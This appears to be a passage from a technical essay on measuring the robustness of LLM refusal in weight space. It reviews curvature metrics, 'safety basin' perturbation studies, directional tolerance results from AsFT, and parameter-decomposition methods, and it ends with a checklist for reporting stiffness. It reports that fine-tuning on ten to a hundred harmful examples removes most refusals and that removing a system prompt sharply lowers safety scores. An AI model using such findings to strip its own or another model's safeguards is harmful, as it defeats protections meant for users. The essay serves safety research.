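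Swapping the curvatures reverses the labels on $a$ and $b$ but changes none of the three numbers. The same is true of any other quantity that depends only on the eigenvalues, because the eigenvectors specify the directions. Changing the curvature along $b$ doesn't affect the largest eigenvalue unless $b$ becomes stiffer than $a$, and it barely affects the trace. It strongly affects the area, but a tenfold change in the curvature along $a$ would have the same effect.

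Even when measured on safety data alone, curvature summed over all directions can hide a critical one. If seven billion directions have an average safety curvature of 0.001, the sum (the trace) is seven million, and adding a direction with a curvature of 100 raises it by only about 0.001%. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) mentions a version of the learning coefficient that can be computed on a chosen subset of the data. This changes which inputs count, but the result is still a single number.

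A single number can still bound the effect of a step in any direction, without identifying individual directions. If the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix on harmful requests is at most 1, then, to second order, no step of length 0.2 produces a divergence above 0.02 nats.

The trace gives a weaker assurance because it describes the average effect of random steps. With seven billion weights, a random step of length $r$ typically has a component of only about $r/84{,}000$ along any given direction. Random steps can therefore leave refusal intact even if a short step in one particular direction would break it.

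### Moving the weights a finite distance

Researchers can change a model's weights and test whether it still refuses, instead of estimating the effect. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* with four open chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Vicuna families. They moved the weights in random directions, scaled so that each layer changed by the same fraction of its own size. At each of 20 steps along each direction, they measured the attack success rate on 80 harmful prompts.

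Small random changes left refusal intact. Refusal collapsed abruptly beyond a certain distance, while scores on math, history and policy questions declined gradually. The researchers called the region where refusal survives a "safety basin". They counted an attack as successful if the response lacked standard refusal phrases. Incoherent text could also meet that criterion, but they report that the models still wrote fluently when the attack success rate was high.

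Similar margins across most of the prompts would explain the sudden collapse. Peng and colleagues had the models choose the most likely token at every step, so a response flips only when the margin crosses zero. In the saturation example, a model that chooses tokens this way refuses every harmful request until $b$ reaches 0.2 and none beyond it. The attack success rate is flat at $b=0$, so its derivatives there can't show how close the threshold is. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss wrongly predicts that the model will reach a 50% refusal probability at $b=3.5$ instead of 0.2. Moving the weights and testing the model gives the correct distance.

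Peng and colleagues compared models using VISAGE, the share of prompts on which an attack failed, averaged over random changes of up to half the size of the weights. The score was 85.3 for a Llama 2 chat model and 73.3 for a Vicuna model (another table in the paper gives 77.4 for Vicuna). After fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 85.2% for Llama and 89.2% for Vicuna. After 100 examples, it was 95.4% and 96.7%. Llama had the higher score and the lower attack success rate in both cases, but two models are too few to establish that VISAGE predicts vulnerability, and Llama still lost nearly all its refusals.

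The score also depends on the inputs. For one Mistral model, removing the default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) lowered the score from 74.1 to 20.8, with the weights unchanged.

Peng and colleagues recognized that random directions are nearly orthogonal to the path that fine-tuning takes, so they moved the weights along the straight line from the original to the fine-tuned model. They found that training on harmful examples carried the model out of the basin. A developer can use this method only after fine-tuning is complete, as with the overlap score from *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*.

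### Unequal tolerance by direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, measured how far a model's weights can move in each of two directions before its safety score passes a chosen limit. One was the alignment direction, which is the difference between the weights of a chat model and those of its base model. The other was the change in weights produced by fine-tuning on harmful data.

| Model | Tolerance along the alignment direction | Tolerance along the harmful direction | Ratio |
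|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

If the safety loss were quadratic, the curvatures would differ by the squares of these ratios, which are about 170, 2,000 and 4,400. An average over random directions, such as VISAGE, would not show these differences.

Yang and colleagues conclude more broadly that steps orthogonal to the alignment direction quickly damage safety. Their table doesn't support this, because they tested only one such direction in each model. In a space with billions of dimensions, nearly every direction is almost orthogonal to the alignment direction, including the random ones that Peng and colleagues found to be fairly safe.

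They also report that the harmful direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.0006 with the alignment direction, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, and take this as a sign that the two are unusually close to orthogonal. But random directions in seven billion dimensions have an expected absolute cosine of only about 0.00001. The 0.0085 figure must come from a much smaller space or from directions that weren't fully random, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

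Their defense adds a penalty during fine-tuning on the part of each weight update that is orthogonal to the alignment direction. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, it lowered the average share of unsafe responses across four models from 43.1% to 7.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the intended task. Harmful responses remained common when the penalty applied to movement along the alignment direction instead. However, that penalty restricts a tiny part of the update, while their defense restricts almost all of it. A fairer comparison would penalize the total size of the update, which would show whether the alignment direction itself contributes to the defense.

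### Using curvature to choose what to test

Finite-distance tests require many responses. Testing three directions as Peng and colleagues did takes $3\times20\times80=4{,}800$ responses, and testing 10,000 weight components the same way would take 16 million. An engineer could use curvature to choose which components to test, but the tests could then correct only false alarms, because any critical component that the curvature measure missed would never be tested.

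To estimate the number of misses, the engineer would also have to test a random sample of the unflagged components. If the sample has 300 components and all are harmless, the engineer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged components are critical. With 9,900 unflagged components, there could still be nearly 100 misses.

### Keeping information about each input

Averaging over inputs makes rare behaviors hard to see, which is a reason to keep the inputs separate. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) uses one gradient per input. Each is the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the difference between the model's output on that input and its output on another input chosen at random. The method then learns a set of directions in weight space such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct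 each gradient approximately.

In the two-parameter example, the gradients for common inputs point along $a$ and those for harmful requests point along $b$. The method could in principle recover both directions and record which inputs use each one. An engineer would then see that $b$ matters to a small group of inputs, even if it contributes very little to the average curvature.

But rarity can still cause problems when the method learns its directions. Training minimizes the reconstruction error over the data. If all gradients are the same size, ignoring those from harmful requests leaves only 0.001% of the squared gradient unexplained. When Chrisman and colleagues decomposed one attention block of a small model trained on children's stories into 100 directions, the reconstruction error was 40%. With an error that large, the learned directions could omit a rare behavior. Including more harmful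 requests in the training data should help.

The method also uses gradients at the current weights, so it is a local estimate. The researchers checked it by moving the weights along the learned directions. In a toy network that squares each of its inputs, this mainly changed the output each direction was supposed to control, but larger steps began to affect the other outputs.

Stochastic parameter decomposition replaces the local estimate with ablation, which weakens or removes parts of the network. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, $W\approx\sum_c u_cv_c^\top$, and learns to predict how important each component is for each input. If the predicted importance is $g$, the component is multiplied by

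$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with $g=1$ keeps its full strength, while one with $g=0$ can have any strength from zero to full. Training requires the output to stay the same under these random ablations and penalizes high values of $g$. The method thus looks for components that can be removed on a given input, in any combination.

Testing combinations helps to detect backup components, which are missed when weights are scored one at a time. If two components can each produce a refusal on their own, some of the random ablations would weaken both at once, so the method can't give both an importance of zero.

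Rarity also matters less here than in an average curvature. Suppose refusal depends on a certain component. Setting its importance to 0 on a harmful request would change the output, while setting it to 1 incurs the penalty. Both effects occur only on harmful requests, so the rarity of those requests doesn't favor either value. Rarity does slow learning, though, and a dataset with no harmful requests provides no evidence about them.

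Ablation can only reveal what the model's current weights do. In the two-parameter example, both weights are zero after training, so ablating them changes nothing, even though moving $b$ by 0.3 would break refusal. Ablation is therefore better for predicting the effects of pruning than those of fine-tuning, which can add something new.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method only on toy networks whose structure they knew, and it recovered that structure closely. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and replaced the random ablations with adversarial ones, which are optimized to do as much damage as possible.

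The method is far from providing a guarantee. An optimizer searched for damaging ablations of supposedly unimportant components. After about 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 nats, and after 320 steps it was 40.2 nats. Even the smaller figure is about 40 times the 0.02 nats needed for Pinsker's inequality to guarantee our limit on refusal. The researchers would like more robustness but don't aim for perfection, because an optimizer can exploit tiny effects in parts of the network that barely contribute to the output.

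Neither approach appears to have a published test on refusal. Chrisman and colleagues mention refusal only as a possible application. The 2026 paper studies how its model predicts pronouns and closes brackets, and edits how the model predicts emoticons. That model was trained on general text and had no safety training, so it had no trained refusals to study.

The paper suggests two extensions that would make such a test more practical. One is to decompose a model using only a chosen subset of the data, which could include harmful requests. The other is to decompose the weight change from a fine-tuning run, which would include weights that the original model didn't use. A fair test would then ablate the components that the method marks as important for refusal and check whether the model still refuses. It would also have to test the components marked as unimportant, and compare both error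 rates with those of a ranking by safety curvature.

### What a report of stiffness should state

"Direction $b$ is sloppy" is too vague to check. The following example describes the saturated version of $b$, for which the curvature was 0.11.

| What to state | Details that affect the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | which loss, which curvature matrix and any approximations | cross-entropy on the choice to refuse or comply, exact Fisher |
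| Targets | recorded or sampled answers, and how the tokens are weighted | both answers, weighted by the model's own probabilities; it refuses 99.995% of the time |
| Inputs | source, number, mix, and whether the model trained on them | harmful requests only |
| Coordinates or metric | full weights or LoRA factors, and how length is measured | Euclidean length in $b$ |
| Size of disturbance | the change that the result is meant to cover | steps of 0.2 in both directions |
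| Behavioral check | how the behavior changes after that disturbance | refusal falls to 50% at $+0.2$ and becomes almost certain at $-0.2$ |

The last two rows show that refusal is lost even though the curvature is low. Without them, a reader would see only the low curvature and might conclude that changing $b$ is safe.

The behavioral check needs enough prompts to support the claim. If a model refuses all 80 prompts in a random sample, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7% at the 95% confidence level. If it refuses all 520 prompts in a larger sample, the upper limit is about 0.6%. These limits apply only to requests like those in the sample, so the check should use prompts from more than one source. It should also include harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass.
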